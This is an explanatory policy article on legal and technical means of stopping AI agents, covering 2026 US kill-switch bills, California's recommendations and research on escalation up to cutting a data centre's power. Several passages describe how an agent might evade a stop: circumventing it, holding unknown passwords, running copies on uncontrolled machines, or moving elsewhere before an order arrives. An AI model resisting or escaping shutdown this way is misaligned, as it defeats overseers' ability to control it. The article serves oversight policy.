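Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a button. A process plant has to shut down in a set order, and stopping one train affects others on the network. Several companies share control of an AI agent, so halting it in one place may not end what it is doing elsewhere, and the agent may find a way around the stop.

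The law has hardly begun to deal with the last kind. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Reactor and machinery standards have included rules on resuming operation for decades.

American lawmakers put forward several measures in 2026:

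| Measure | Main provision on stopping | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to slow, suspend or shut them down | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced 23 July, still in committee in mid-September |
| California's recommendations | Companies must have verified shutdown plans | State officials, in an emergency | Published 18 November, not law |
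| SAFE AI Act (House) | Emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" | The federal government | Outline released 19 November |

Under the House kill switch bill, a company without the required switch could face penalties of $2 million a day, and a company that defied an order could face $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill allows intervention in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), this means a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. An official would therefore have to judge whether the action was risky and whether the developer intended it.

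In September, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Bolt (2026) describes this approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of the question on 18 September but did not require a shutdown capability. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one. The resulting recommendations would let the state act when a company refuses to, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

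In the published accounts of these proposals, a person decides when to stop a system, and none describes a measured value at which it must stop by itself. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the California and SAFE AI proposals. Legislators have some excuse, because nobody can yet define an AI catastrophe with a number. They could still require automatic limits on narrower quantities, such as an agent's spending or its access to outside networks, and leave companies to justify the settings.

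### Carrying out an order to stop

A shutdown order works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may not be the model's developer. Each also offers narrow and broad actions, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Officials therefore have to find out where an incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Grid engineers answer the same questions years in advance, when they set relays.

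Colgan and colleagues examined the last resort, cutting the electricity. They describe six steps of escalation:

1. Detect the problem.
2. Disconnect the agent from networks and cancel its passwords.
3. Shut down the model.
4. Shut down the data centre.
5. Force other companies to cut the data centre's network connections.
6. Cut its power from the grid.

Each step can fail. For example, the agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on machines the developer does not control.

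The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. They would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could do it. An agent that could move to other machines before officials could issue an order would escape.

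Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not turn it off, because its backup power takes over, as happened across Virginia in July 2026.
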